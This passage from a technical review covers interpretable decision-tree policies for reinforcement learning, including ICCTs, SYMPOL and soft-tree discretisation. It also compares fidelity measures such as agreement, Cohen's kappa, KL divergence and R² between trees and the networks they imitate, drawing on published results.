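Interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs) limit how many inputs each leaf can use. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, introduced them for actions such as steering and acceleration. They learn by reinforcement learning without a teacher, and their nodes make single-feature, yes-or-no tests even during training. Each leaf has a selector weight for every input. It keeps the *e* inputs with the largest selector weights, S, and outputs

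*a* = Σ_{j ∈ S} (β_j *x*_j + φ_j)

where β_j is the weight on input *j* and φ_j is a constant. With *e* = 0, the leaf stores a single number instead. If there are several outputs, such as two engines, each has its own linear function.

The table shows average returns for different values of *e*. The inverted pendulum is a version of cart-pole with a continuous push, and its maximum return is 1,000. Lane-keeping has 12 inputs, and all its trees have 16 leaves.

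| Inputs per linear function | Inverted pendulum | Lunar lander | Lane-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 984 (32 leaves) | 192 (32 leaves) | 374 |
| 1 | 1,000 (8 leaves) | 190 (8 leaves) | 438 |
| 2 | 1,000 (4 leaves) | 258 (8 leaves) | 459 |
| 3 | 1,000 (2 leaves) | 276 (8 leaves) | 449 |
| All | 1,000 (2 leaves) | 301 (8 leaves) | 477 |
| Large neural network | 1,000 | 299 | 478 |

On the pendulum, one test and two linear functions replaced a 31-test tree. On lane-keeping, the linear leaves increased the return without reducing the number of nodes, and most of the gain came from the first two inputs. When Paleja and colleagues separately varied the number of leaves and the number of inputs per leaf on lunar lander, adding inputs helped more than adding leaves.

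But linear leaves didn't help in every task. In a traffic task on a figure-of-eight track, ICCTs with all the inputs at each leaf scored 994, while an ordinary tree with 16 constant leaves scored 1,114. That tree was trained with DAgger to copy the large network, which scored 1,104, so constant leaves were enough to copy the policy here.

For example, one leaf of the lunar-lander tree applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is positive. It sets the main engine to 2.1 × tilt + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × tilt − 0.5. A reader can work out from the second formula, without running the policy, that the side thrust changes direction at a tilt of about 0.05 radians.

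In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain that they limit the inputs because a linear function of many features would no longer be interpretable. They also argue that a large enough ICCT can approximate any continuous function, even with constant leaves. Linear leaves therefore allow a smaller tree but do not widen the range of possible policies.

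Penalising large weights simplifies the leaves less effectively. It scored 466 on lane-keeping, but it made weights small rather than exactly zero, so a reader would still have to consider 12 weights at each leaf.

### Learning which nodes to remove

The size of an ICCT is fixed before training. *SPLIT-PO*, a bachelor's thesis (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025), adds a gate to each inner node so that training can remove unnecessary tests. Each gate has a number *g*, and the node is active if σ(*g*) is at least 0.5. An active node tests its input as usual, while an inactive one sends every input to the right, so nothing can reach the nodes and leaves on its left. If the root of a tree with eight leaves becomes inactive, four of the leaves are removed.

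Training adds λ Σ σ(*g*) to the loss, which penalizes each active gate, so a gate stays active only if its test improves the return enough. A larger λ should produce a smaller tree. Like ICCTs, these trees are trained with reinforcement learning, but the same penalty could be added to a mimic tree's loss.

On lunar lander, with all the inputs available, training removed every test from the tree and left a single leaf. That leaf scored 285 on average, compared with 287 for a neural network with 69,124 parameters. With eight inputs and two outputs, the leaf needs only 18 parameters, and a fixed function keeps its outputs within range. The thesis counts 221 parameters because it includes the inactive parts of the tree.

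This result makes lunar lander with continuous actions a weak test of tree structure. If one linear function is nearly as good as the network, a tree with eight linear leaves may do well mostly because of its leaves, with little contribution from its branching.

Hellouin de Menibus also reports that SPLIT-PO beat ICCTs when each leaf used one or two inputs. With two inputs, SPLIT-PO had a return of 245 and ICCTs had 78. But he couldn't run the original ICCT code, so he compared SPLIT-PO with his own version. Paleja and colleagues had reported a return of 258 for ICCTs with two inputs, so SPLIT-PO's advantage may be due to a weaker implementation of ICCTs. He acknowledges this and says the ten-week project left little time for tuning.

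### Fewer nodes or simpler nodes

Counting nodes or parameters doesn't show which tree is easier to understand. Paleja and colleagues say it is unclear how tree depth, the number of inputs per leaf and interpretability are related. They add that a continuous output such as a steering angle may need further processing before end users can understand it.

Whether constant or linear leaves are better depends partly on what the reader wants to know. A constant leaf shows directly what a car will do under given conditions, while with a linear leaf the reader has to calculate the output, or find the largest and smallest outputs in the region. A linear leaf's weights show how the car reacts to drifting, but with constant leaves the reader would have to compare several to find this out.

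Linear leaves carry another risk for mimic trees, whose training data may cover only part of the possible inputs. A constant leaf returns the same output for every input, while a linear leaf extends its slope indefinitely. For example, the slower steering leaf would turn a car five metres off centre by 0.25 radians, even if the teacher had never been more than a metre off centre. Limiting outputs to the range seen in training would prevent the most extreme cases, but it wouldn't make the tree agree with the teacher on those inputs.

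## Turning a soft tree into yes-or-no rules

A person can't follow a trained soft tree as a set of rules, because every node weighs all the features and every input goes partly down both branches. Researchers therefore often convert it into an ordinary tree, with one feature and one threshold at each node. They call this discretisation or crispification. The converted tree can behave very differently from the original.

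### The standard procedure

Later studies mostly use or criticise the procedure that Silva and colleagues described in 2020. For a node with weights *w* and bias *b*, it works as follows:

1. Find the feature with the largest weight, *w*_k, and discard the other features.
2. Divide the bias by this weight to get a threshold in the feature's own units, −*b*/*w*_k.
3. Replace the sigmoid with a comparison. If the feature is above the threshold, the input goes right, and otherwise it goes left.
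4. At each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

In the cart-pole tree from the earlier worked example, the root has weights (3, 1) for angle and angular velocity and a bias of 0, so it becomes "angle above 0". The left child becomes "angular velocity above 0.4". The right child also becomes "angle above 0", but every input that reaches it has already passed that test, so one of its leaves can never be used. The tree now pushes right if the pole leans right or swings right faster than 0.4 radians per second, and otherwise pushes left.

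Much larger trees shrink in the same way. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, discretised soft trees of depth 7, which have 255 nodes including leaves. Removing the redundant parts left 16.5 nodes on average. Some tests were redundant because they repeated earlier ones, and others because their thresholds were outside the feature's possible range. For example, a node with a bias of 2 and a largest weight of 0.5 gets a threshold of −4, which sends every input down the same branch if the feature only varies between −1 and 1.

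### Negative weights

A large negative weight influences a node as much as a large positive one, but the formula in Silva and colleagues' paper picks the largest weight without taking absolute values. Ding and colleagues give the same formula for their own experiments. With weights of −3 for angle and 1 for angular velocity, the formula keeps angular velocity, although the weight for angle is three times as large in absolute value. If the signs of the weights were random, the formula would miss the most influential feature at half of the nodes, because that feature's weight would be negative.

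The procedure can also reverse the comparison. A node with weights (−3, −1) for angle and velocity and a bias of 0 sends an input right when 3 × angle + velocity is below zero. The formula keeps velocity, the less important feature, because −1 is larger than −3. The procedure as written then tests velocity in the wrong direction, sending the input right when it is above zero. Paleja and colleagues give a correct version, which picks the weight with the largest absolute value and reverses the inequality when that weight is negative. For this node, it sends the input right when the angle is below zero.

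### Hardening the branches and dropping features

Even with the signs handled correctly, discretisation changes the tree by sending each input down a single branch and ignoring all but one feature at each node.

Dropping features can change which branch an input takes. Suppose the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right but is swinging left at 0.5 radians per second. The root's score is 3 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the soft node gives more weight to the left branch, and the soft tree as a whole gives more weight to pushing left. The single-feature rule "angle above 0" sends the same input down the right branch, and the discretised tree pushes right. A tree with hard branches that kept both features would still push left.

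Hardening alone can also change an action when the soft tree averages its leaves. At an angle of 0.05 and a velocity of 0.1, the average slightly favours pushing left, but following the more likely branch at each node leads to a leaf that strongly favours pushing right.

The feature with the largest weight isn't always the best one to keep, because a weight's effect depends on how much its feature varies. Suppose the angle is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2 and the velocity between −1 and 1, independently of each other. The rule "angle above 0" then disagrees with the two-feature test in 35% of states, while "velocity above 0" disagrees in only 15%. The velocity has a third of the angle's weight but five times its range. Multiplying each weight by its feature's typical spread before choosing would avoid this mistake.

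Dropping a feature is also equivalent to assuming it equals zero. If the feature usually has some other value, the threshold will be wrong unless someone adjusts it.

These errors accumulate along a path. If each of seven nodes independently sent a fifth of its inputs the wrong way, only 21% of inputs would reach the correct leaf, although some of the others would reach a leaf that gives the same action.

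### Results for trees that copy a teacher

Ding and colleagues measured the loss for trees that imitated hand-written controllers. Agreement is the share of states in which the tree chose the teacher's action.

| Task | Tree | Agreement before | Agreement after | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Soft, depth 3 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 500 | 42.5 |
| Cart-pole | Cascading, 2+2 | 96.6% | 81.9% | 500 | 489 |
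| Lunar lander | Soft, depth 7 | 88.9% | 62.7% | 194 | −233 |
| Lunar lander | Cascading, 3+2 | 90.4% | 64.6% | 199.5 | 7.1 |

On cart-pole, which has two actions, the discretised soft tree chose the same action as its teacher no more often than random guessing would. Trees of depth 2 and 4 did no better. On lunar lander, where a return above 200 counts as a successful landing, none of the discretised trees came close to 200.

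Dropping features probably caused most of the soft trees' performance loss on lunar lander. Ding and colleagues mention that in three depth-5 trees for this task, most branch probabilities along the chosen path were already close to 1, so hardening them would have changed little. The signed formula may have made the loss worse. If their code followed it literally, the results overstate how much performance a careful discretisation would lose.

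The cascading trees had an advantage in this comparison because discretisation leaves their learned features as weighted sums of the raw inputs. The discretised 2+2 tree for cart-pole has 52 parameters, and 32 of them are weights that define its features. The tree keeps some of its performance by remaining partly oblique, and a reader still has to interpret those weights.

Ding and colleagues also discretised one part of each cascade at a time. In the 2+2 cart-pole tree, agreement fell to 91.6% when they converted only the first tree and to 82.9% when they converted only the second. In the 3+2 lunar-lander tree, converting only the first tree did more damage, lowering the average return to −14, compared with 151 for converting only the second. The cascade's advantage wasn't reliable, since a 2+3 cascade on lunar lander fell from 88.3% agreement to 35.9%, well below any of the discretised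 soft trees.

### Results for trees trained on reward

Other researchers have discretised soft trees that learned from reward without a teacher.

| Study | Task | Return of soft tree | Return after discretisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 |
| Silva and colleagues | Lunar lander | 97.9 | −88 |
| Silva and colleagues | Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| Paleja and colleagues | Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 5 |
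| Paleja and colleagues | Lunar lander, continuous actions | 226 | −452 |
| Paleja and colleagues | Lane-keeping | 465 | −43,526 |

Silva and colleagues' cart-pole result shows that discretisation can work almost perfectly, but it may not be typical, because they tried several tree sizes and reported the agents with the highest rewards. When Marton and colleagues repeated the test with five training runs, discretisation cut the average return on cart-pole from 500 to 128.

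Silva and colleagues also compared their discretised trees with ordinary trees fitted to the actions of the best model on each task. The ordinary trees scored only 66.3 on cart-pole. That baseline looks weak, since Marton and colleagues' ordinary trees scored 446 to 476 by copying a network, and Dahlin and colleagues' three-node tree got a perfect score on a shorter version of the task.

The inverted pendulum shows most clearly how hardening hurts a continuous policy. Paleja and colleagues' soft tree had one decision node and two leaves, and each leaf stored one push. The tree blended the two pushes in proportions that depended on all four inputs, so it could produce any push between them. After hardening, it could produce only the two stored pushes and chose between them using a single input.

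Rule lists are trees in which one branch of every node leads straight to a leaf. They are even simpler to read, but conversion hurt their performance no less. In Silva and colleagues' tests, the return of a rule list fell from 500 to 414 on cart-pole and from 84.5 to −78.4 on lunar lander.

### Raising β and shrinking weights during training

One way to reduce the loss is to raise β gradually during training, which brings the branches closer to their final yes-or-no form before conversion. Starting with a low β avoids the saturation described earlier, and raising it slowly lets the filters and leaves adjust as the branches sharpen.

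In the bridge study's test on made-up data, raising β from 1 to 100 reduced the accuracy lost by hardening to 0.1 percentage points. With β fixed at 0.01, the soft tree scored 46.9% and the hardened tree 27.05%, barely better than guessing among four classes. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* also warns that starting with branches that are too soft can lower the final accuracy. The hardened trees in this test kept their oblique splits, so the figures don't measure how much accuracy is lost by dropping features.

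Sparsity penalties can reduce this disagreement. A common one adds λ Σ|*w*| to the loss, which pushes each weight towards zero unless its feature reduces the error enough to offset the penalty. If a penalty reduced the velocity's weight in the example from 1 to 0.1, the rule "angle above 0" would disagree with the node in about 4% of states instead of 35%. The penalty would also change the node's original rule, but this would happen during training, when the other nodes and leaves could still compensate.

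How few features a penalty leaves in each node depends on the data. With Yang's penalty, nodes for images of digits still effectively used about nine pixels each, so converting them into single-pixel tests would discard most of what they use. Silva and colleagues add that a node with only one non-zero weight is still soft because of the sigmoid, so a penalty would have to be combined with sharper branches.

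### Making hard decisions during training

Paleja and colleagues' ICCTs avoid the final conversion altogether, because their nodes make hard decisions from the start. Training uses gradients from a soft version, which is known as the straight-through method. For the node with weights (3, 1), a bias of 0 and the input (0.1, −0.5), it works like this:

1. Apply a softmax to the absolute weights, which gives 0.88 for the angle and 0.12 for the velocity.
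2. Replace the larger number with 1 and the other with 0, and multiply the original weights by these. This leaves (3, 0).
3. Calculate the score, 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. It is positive, so send the whole input right.
4. Continue to a leaf and calculate the loss from its output.
5. To calculate the gradients, use the slopes of the soft functions, as if the selection had been 0.88 and 0.12 and the probability of going right had been 0.57.

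In code, the trick is to output *hard* + *soft* − *soft*, with the last term treated as a constant. The two soft terms cancel in the output, but only the first soft term contributes a gradient.

This lets a node change which feature it tests. Suppose going right was a mistake, so training needs to lower the score. By the soft slopes, increasing the angle's weight would raise the score at a rate of 0.184, and increasing the velocity's weight would lower it at a rate of 0.084. Gradient descent therefore reduces the angle's weight and increases the velocity's, even though the velocity had no effect on the output. If enough inputs shift the weights in the same direction, the velocity's weight becomes the larger one and the node starts to test velocity instead.

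The gradient is only an approximation, since it belongs to a different function from the one that produced the output. It can point the wrong way, but it worked well in Paleja and colleagues' tests. On the four driving tasks, they compared discretised soft trees with ICCTs that had the same number of leaves (16) and also stored a constant at each leaf:

| Task | Discretised soft tree | ICCT with constant leaves |
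|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping | −43,526 | 374 |
| Single-lane ring | 68 | 121 |
| Multi-lane ring | 665 | 1,272 |
| Figure-of-eight | 323 | 1,004 |

A variant of the ICCT added random noise when choosing features and branches, using a popular technique called Gumbel-Softmax. The noise brought back a gap between performance in training and in use. On lunar lander with one input per linear function, the noisy version scored 113 with the noise on and −20 after conversion to fixed choices, while the standard ICCT scored 190.

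### SYMPOL

SYMPOL, by Marton and colleagues, applies the same principle to trees with constant leaves. It builds on GradTree, the gradient-trained classifier from the first section. In an ICCT, a node's weights determine both the feature it tests and the threshold it uses. A SYMPOL node stores these separately, as a selection score and a threshold for each feature.

For example, a node might have selection scores of 1.2 for the angle and 1.0 for the velocity, with stored thresholds of 0 and −0.5. Because the angle has the higher score, the node tests whether the angle is above 0. If an update raises the velocity's score above the angle's, the node tests whether the velocity is above −0.5 instead. In both cases the output comes from a hard test, and straight-through gradients adjust the scores and thresholds.

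Such a switch near the root can redirect most states at once, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL therefore increases the amount of experience it collects between updates, up to 128 times the starting amount, and enlarges its training batches at the same rate. It also uses weight decay to keep the selection scores small, so nodes can change features more easily. During training, a separate neural network estimates how good each state is, but the finished policy is only the tree. Removing any of these components lowered average performance.

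The table shows average returns over 25 test episodes. The ordinary trees learned to copy the neural network and had a maximum depth of 8.

| Policy | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Discretised soft tree | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Ordinary tree | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 |
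| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

SYMPOL beat the discretised soft trees on every task. Its trees averaged 50.5 nodes after pruning, which made them larger than the discretised soft trees but much smaller than the ordinary trees, which averaged 291.6. The comparison with the soft trees somewhat favours SYMPOL, because the researchers tuned SYMPOL's settings for the final tree but tuned the soft trees' settings before discretisation.

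Marton and colleagues say that SYMPOL has no information loss, meaning that the tree a person reads is the tree that training optimised. SYMPOL can still perform much worse than a network, as it did on lunar lander. The single-feature format may not be the main reason, because hard trees can come close to landing successfully. Paleja and colleagues' ICCTs with constant leaves earned 192 on the continuous version of that task.

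Single-feature tests suit some tasks better than others. In small grid worlds, where the inputs record which object is in which square, SYMPOL did about as well as the network, or better. In a grid world with a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the network 0.760. A soft tree also scored 0.953, but its score fell to 0.381 after discretisation.

ICCTs and SYMPOL both learned from reward in these experiments, but the straight-through method also works with other losses. Researchers could train the same kind of hard tree on a teacher's action probabilities, then measure fidelity on the rules a person would read instead of on an unconverted soft tree.

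### Newer methods

In his 2026 thesis, Marton brings together GradTree, SYMPOL and GRANDE, which trains ensembles of hard trees by gradient descent. Discretisation is still used, for example in the asymmetric heat-pump trees from 2025.

*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) keeps the weighted sums and makes only the branching hard. For regression, training starts by combining several of the best-matching leaves and gradually reduces them to one. It then fixes the inner nodes and tunes only the leaf models so they can adjust to the hard branches. Keeping the weighted sums avoids the loss from dropping features, but a reader still has to interpret several weights at each node.

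## Measuring how closely the tree follows the network

A fidelity score compares two models' outputs on a particular set of inputs. Researchers calculate it in several ways, and the results can conflict. For example, a tree can choose the teacher's action in most states and still crash the lander. It can also nearly match the teacher's probabilities but choose a different action.

### Agreement on the top choice

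The simplest measure is agreement, the share of inputs for which the tree and the teacher have the same top choice.

Agreement can be high even if the tree has learned almost nothing. Suppose a heating policy leaves the heating off in 90% of states. A tree with a single leaf that always outputs "off" agrees with it 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two models chose independently, each keeping its own overall frequency of each choice. For the constant tree, p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ is 0. A better tree might turn the heating on in half of the states where the teacher does, and in no others. Its agreement is 95%, only five points higher than the constant tree's, but its κ is 0.64.

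*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes another option for imbalanced data, which is to report agreement separately for each class. The constant tree would score 100% on "off" and 0% on "on", which shows where it fails. But neither correction accounts for how far the teacher scored its choice above the alternatives, or how much worse the result of a different choice would be.

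### Differences between probabilities

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the heat-pump researchers used to decide where to grow their trees, compares all the probabilities. For a teacher with probabilities T_k and a mimic with probabilities M_k, it is

D = Σ_k T_k log(T_k/M_k)

It equals the cross-entropy between teacher and mimic minus the lowest value that cross-entropy could have, so a perfect match scores 0. Two examples with two actions show how it can conflict with agreement:

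| Teacher's probabilities | Mimic's probabilities | Same top choice? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | No | 0.0008 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.51, 0.49 | Yes | 0.62 |

In the first row, the teacher gives the actions nearly equal probabilities, so the disagreement reveals little about the quality of the copy. In the second, the tree favors the right action only slightly, while the teacher favors it strongly. If the tree sampled its actions from these probabilities, it would take the wrong one almost half the time.

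The divergence depends on the order of the two models, and swapping them in the second row changes it from 0.62 to 1.57. It is also infinite if the mimic gives zero probability to an action that the teacher sometimes takes, which happens with ordinary trees that store only one action per leaf. The root-mean-square difference between the probabilities, which *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses, is the same in either order and is always finite. It is 0.02 in the first row and 0.48 in the second.

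### Values, returns and costly mistakes

For a teacher that outputs numbers, such as action values or house prices, a common measure is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)²/Σ(f − f̄)²

Here f is the teacher's output, g is the mimic's, and f̄ is the teacher's average output. A perfect copy scores 1, a mimic that always outputs f̄ scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

A tree with a high R² can still make bad decisions, for the same reason that small regression trees did badly on cart-pole. If a teacher's action values are spread evenly between 0 and 200 and each of the tree's predictions is 2 too high or 2 too low, its R² is 0.999, but it can choose the wrong action wherever two actions' values differ by only 1.

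The difference in return measures the consequences directly. Researchers run both policies and subtract the tree's average return from the teacher's. Two results from Ding and colleagues show how little agreement can reveal about this difference:

| Task | Tree | Agreement with teacher | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Discretised cascade, depth 1+2 | 83.8% | 498 |
| Lunar lander | Soft tree, depth 4 | 85.4% | 58 |

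The cart-pole tree differed from its teacher in about one state in six and still came within three points of the maximum return of 500. The lunar-lander tree matched its teacher slightly more often but fell far short of the 200 points that count as a successful landing. Its return varied by ±246, so the average is imprecise. In both cases, the teacher was a hand-written controller and the tree used its most probable leaf.

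Two policies can earn the same return in different ways, and return can't distinguish between trees that all reach a task's maximum.

Cost-weighted disagreement combines the two kinds of measure. It is the value lost by taking the tree's action, according to the teacher's estimates, V(s) − Q(s, tree's action), averaged over states. For example, suppose the teacher always takes the action with the higher estimated value, and its estimates for the two actions are 180 and 179 in calm states and 150 and 10 in critical states. A tree that disagrees with the teacher in 10 of 100 states, all calm, has an average loss of 0.1. A tree that disagrees in only one of 100 states, a critical one, has an average loss of 1.4, even though its agreement is 99% instead of 90%.

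This average multiplied by the number of steps equals the return the tree loses compared with the teacher. Bastani and colleagues proved this version of the identity that underlies the policy improvement criterion. It requires true values rather than a network's estimates, and an average over the states the tree itself visits. The measure also ignores harmless disagreements, which might matter to someone trying to explain the teacher's behavior.

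### The inputs and the readout

These figures mean little unless we know which inputs were used. Marton and colleagues illustrate this with a synthetic two-feature dataset in which most points lie in a small corner of the space. Trees fitted to random inputs copied the network over the large, nearly empty area but not in the corner, so they agreed with the network on at most 36.2% of the data points.

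For a policy, the inputs might be states from the teacher's episodes, states from the tree's own episodes or an evenly spaced grid. The teacher's episodes leave out states that the tree reaches through its mistakes, a gap that DAgger fills during training. For a local surrogate, the neighbourhood needs to be stated. *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, for example, draws 50,000 artificial inputs within a fixed radius of the input being explained.

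A soft tree's score also depends on the readout, which is either one leaf's prediction or the average over all leaves. In the worked cart-pole tree, with an angle of 0.05 and a velocity of 0.1, the probability of "push right" was 0.9 at the most probable leaf and 0.49 on average. If the teacher's probability is 0.8, the single leaf agrees with the teacher and has a divergence of 0.04, while the average disagrees and has a divergence of 0.21.

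Ding and colleagues report 87.6% agreement for soft trees of depth 5 on lunar lander in their main results. In an appendix, they report 95.9%, 97.9% and 97.8% for three soft trees of the same depth on the same task. They don't explain the difference, which could come from the test states or the readout, so both details should accompany every agreement figure.

### Which measures predict return

Dahlin and colleagues applied several measures to the same soft and ordinary trees. They recorded return, the number of parameters and agreement on a grid of states. They also compared what they called empirical value functions:

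1. Start the teacher and the tree from the same set of states.
2. Run each one to the end of the episode and record its return.
3. Calculate the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of returns.
4. Divide it by the tree's largest absolute return.

On mountain car, agreement was a better guide to a tree's performance than the value error, even though the value error reflects whole episodes and so seems the more likely predictor. The value error, measured from 400 starting points, hardly changed with the depth of the tree, although the returns did. Agreement, measured on 10,000 states, peaked at depth 5 among soft trees, which was also the depth with the highest return, and deeper soft trees seemed to overfit. Among ordinary trees, agreement rose all the way to depth 9, and the deeper trees also played better.

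On cart-pole, neither measure clearly tracked the soft trees' returns. The depth-9 soft tree had the highest agreement, but the paper doesn't list it among the soft trees that matched the teacher's return. The discussion contradicts this by naming the depth-6 tree as the only soft tree with high agreement that fell short of that return.

The grid itself may be part of the problem. Dahlin and colleagues point out that it covers cart positions and pole angles far from where episodes start, so a good controller may rarely encounter many of these states. The grid also leaves out many states that every controller visits, because it limits the cart's velocity to between −0.05 and 0.05, while a single push in the standard simulator changes the velocity by about 0.2.

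For the car-racing game, where a grid of images would be impractical, the researchers measured agreement on recorded frames. Kernel machines, which compare each new input with stored examples, were unusable as drivers when their agreement was about 60% or less, and matched the teacher when it was perfect. But the test frames were a random tenth of the frames from the same recorded laps, so many were probably almost identical to training frames, making perfect agreement easier to reach than on a new lap.

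### Close values and robust teachers

Green and Sheppard give a clearer example of value error failing to predict return. Their comparison of U-trees copied from more and less robust DQNs, described earlier for cart-pole, covered three tasks. They measured each DQN's robustness by adding increasing random noise to its action values until its median return dropped below the worst of ten noise-free results. The ranges in the table cover four ways of pruning the trees.

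| Task | Teacher | Teacher's return | Median value error | Trees' return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Less robust | 500 | 1.1 to 3.3 | 15 to 19 |
| Cart-pole | More robust | 500 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 54 to 75 |
| Mountain car | Less robust | −147 | 131 to 158 | −200 |
| Mountain car | More robust | −141 | 462 to 497 | −153 to −156 |
| Acrobot | Less robust | −78 | 25 to 26 | −306 to −397 |
| Acrobot | More robust | −75 | 21 to 22 | −247 to −352 |

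On mountain car, the trees with about three times as much value error as the others played much better. The others never reached the top of the hill, and neither did an agent choosing at random. The more robust teacher produced significantly better mimics with all four pruning methods on cart-pole and mountain car, but with only two of the four on acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-part pendulum.

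A tree's errors act like noise in the teacher's action values, so a policy that tolerates noise should be easier to copy. This explanation fits most of the results, but each task had only one pair of teachers, and the two could also have differed in other ways. Longer training doesn't explain the pattern, because the more robust teacher on cart-pole had less training.

The value errors are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, Green and Sheppard calculated them from the averaged predictions of five trees, while the returns come from trees playing individually. Averaging usually reduces error, so a single tree's errors were probably larger than those in the table. Second, in mountain car, with a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, correct values lie between −100 and 0. Errors above 400 therefore mean that the teacher's values, the trees' values or both were far outside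 that range. A teacher with such inaccurate values can still play well, because its policy depends only on which action has the highest value.

### A tree that outperformed its teacher

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) fits an ordinary tree with 100 leaves to a neural policy. The policy prevents overloads in a simulated electricity grid by switching connections at the grid's 14 substations, choosing from 219 actions. For the training data, the researchers recorded only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, and drew three actions per state from the policy's probabilities.

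On test states, the tree chose the teacher's most probable action 78.3% of the time and one of the teacher's three most probable actions 99.9% of the time. The second measure is a lenient test of imitation here because two actions dominated the teacher's choices, with about 2,700 and 1,540 uses in the recorded data. If both are usually among the top three, a tree could score close to 100% by always choosing the same one.

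The paper doesn't report chance-corrected agreement (κ), but its description of the tree allows a rough estimate. One leaf near the top covers 89.6% of samples and predicts the most common action. If test states reach that leaf at the same rate, the tree chooses other actions in at most 10.4% of them. The most common action must then account for at least 67.9 of the 78.3 percentage points of agreement, so a policy that always chose it would agree with the teacher at least 67.9% of the time, and κ would be at most about 0.45. This estimate could be wrong, because the diagram shows only the top three levels of a tree with a depth of 18, and the apparent leaf may split further down.

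The tree also did better than its teacher. Over 100 test episodes of up to three weeks each, its mean reward was 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the teacher and 1,821 for doing nothing. The tree kept the grid running to the end in 59 episodes and the teacher in 37. A random forest fitted to the same data agreed with the teacher in only 63.3% of test states but earned almost the same reward as the tree.

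Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the teacher was only partly trained and sometimes picked a poor action at random, while the tree always picks the same action in a given state. Having the teacher always take its most probable action would show how much of the gain comes from removing this randomness.

High reward also concealed a risk. In one episode that the tree completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

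The two policies also relied on different information. The researchers shuffled the values of each input to measure how much it mattered, and found that the teacher depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree depended mainly on how the substations were connected. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar gap for language models, where matching predictions did not mean that both models relied on the same inputs.

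### Trees built from a network's weights

People who want to explain a network can't always get its training data, which may contain confidential records. Random inputs are a poor substitute, as the credit-card example showed. Marton and colleagues avoid this problem with a second neural network, called an I-Net, that takes the first network's weights as input and outputs a complete tree:

1. Generate many artificial data sets, drawing each feature from one of five families of distributions.
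2. Train a network on each data set and save its weights.
3. Train the I-Net to turn each set of weights into a tree. The loss compares the tree's predictions with the network's on the data that trained that network.
4. Give the finished I-Net the weights of a new network and read off the tree.

The last step needs no data but does need the weights, so it won't work for someone who can only query the network. The table shows average agreement on real test data from eight data sets. Each soft tree uses its most probable leaf.

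| Kind of tree | I-Net | Best of three sampling methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.2% | 73.2% |
| Soft | 92.1% | 82.8% |

Some of these scores would look less impressive after correcting for chance. On the credit-card data, the I-Net's ordinary tree agreed with the network on 75.8% of cases. The tree from random inputs predicted a default for all but seven of the 30,000 clients and agreed with the network on 25.3% of cases, so the network must predict a default for only about a quarter of clients. Always predicting "no default" would therefore match the network about 75% of the time. The I-Net tree first tests whether the last payment was at least three months late, which is much more plausible than the sampled tree's payment threshold. But beating a constant prediction by about one point is little evidence that the network uses that test. The I-Net's soft tree agreed with the network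 on 83.3% of cases in the same data, which is more convincing.

### Soft trees as local surrogates

A copy may be easier to make if it only has to match the network near one input. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) replaced LIME's usual linear model with a soft tree. They sampled points around an input as LIME does, fitted an ordinary tree to the black-box model's outputs, rewrote the tree as a small neural network with smooth splits, and tuned that network by gradient descent. The tuning was essential because, in a test on wine data, softening the splits without it distorted the tree's decision regions.

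The black-box model in the main experiments was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table shows R² between each surrogate and the network on the sampled inputs, for four of the eight data sets.

| Data set | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
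| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |

The soft tree beat the ordinary tree on all eight data sets and the linear surrogate on all but Ames Housing, where the network was probably close to linear around most inputs, which would favour the linear model. The soft tree's explanations also varied more between repeated runs, most clearly on Digits.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos don't mention holding out any of the sampled inputs when fitting the surrogates. If they scored the surrogates on the samples used to fit them, the more flexible soft tree had an advantage. The local score of 0.960 also isn't comparable with a global tree's fidelity.

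### Whether a faithful copy keeps what makes the network accurate

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still miss the part of the network's outputs that makes the network better than a simple model, because that part may be small. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) argues that people often treat high fidelity as a sign that a surrogate has captured what the network learned about the task.

Eshbaugh measured how closely a linear surrogate follows a network with a "linearity score", the R² between the network's outputs and those of the linear model that best fits them. For a network predicting medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. Measured against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data had 0.78, and the surrogate had only 0.67. The surrogate matched the network closely but predicted costs less accurately than the linear model trained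 without it.

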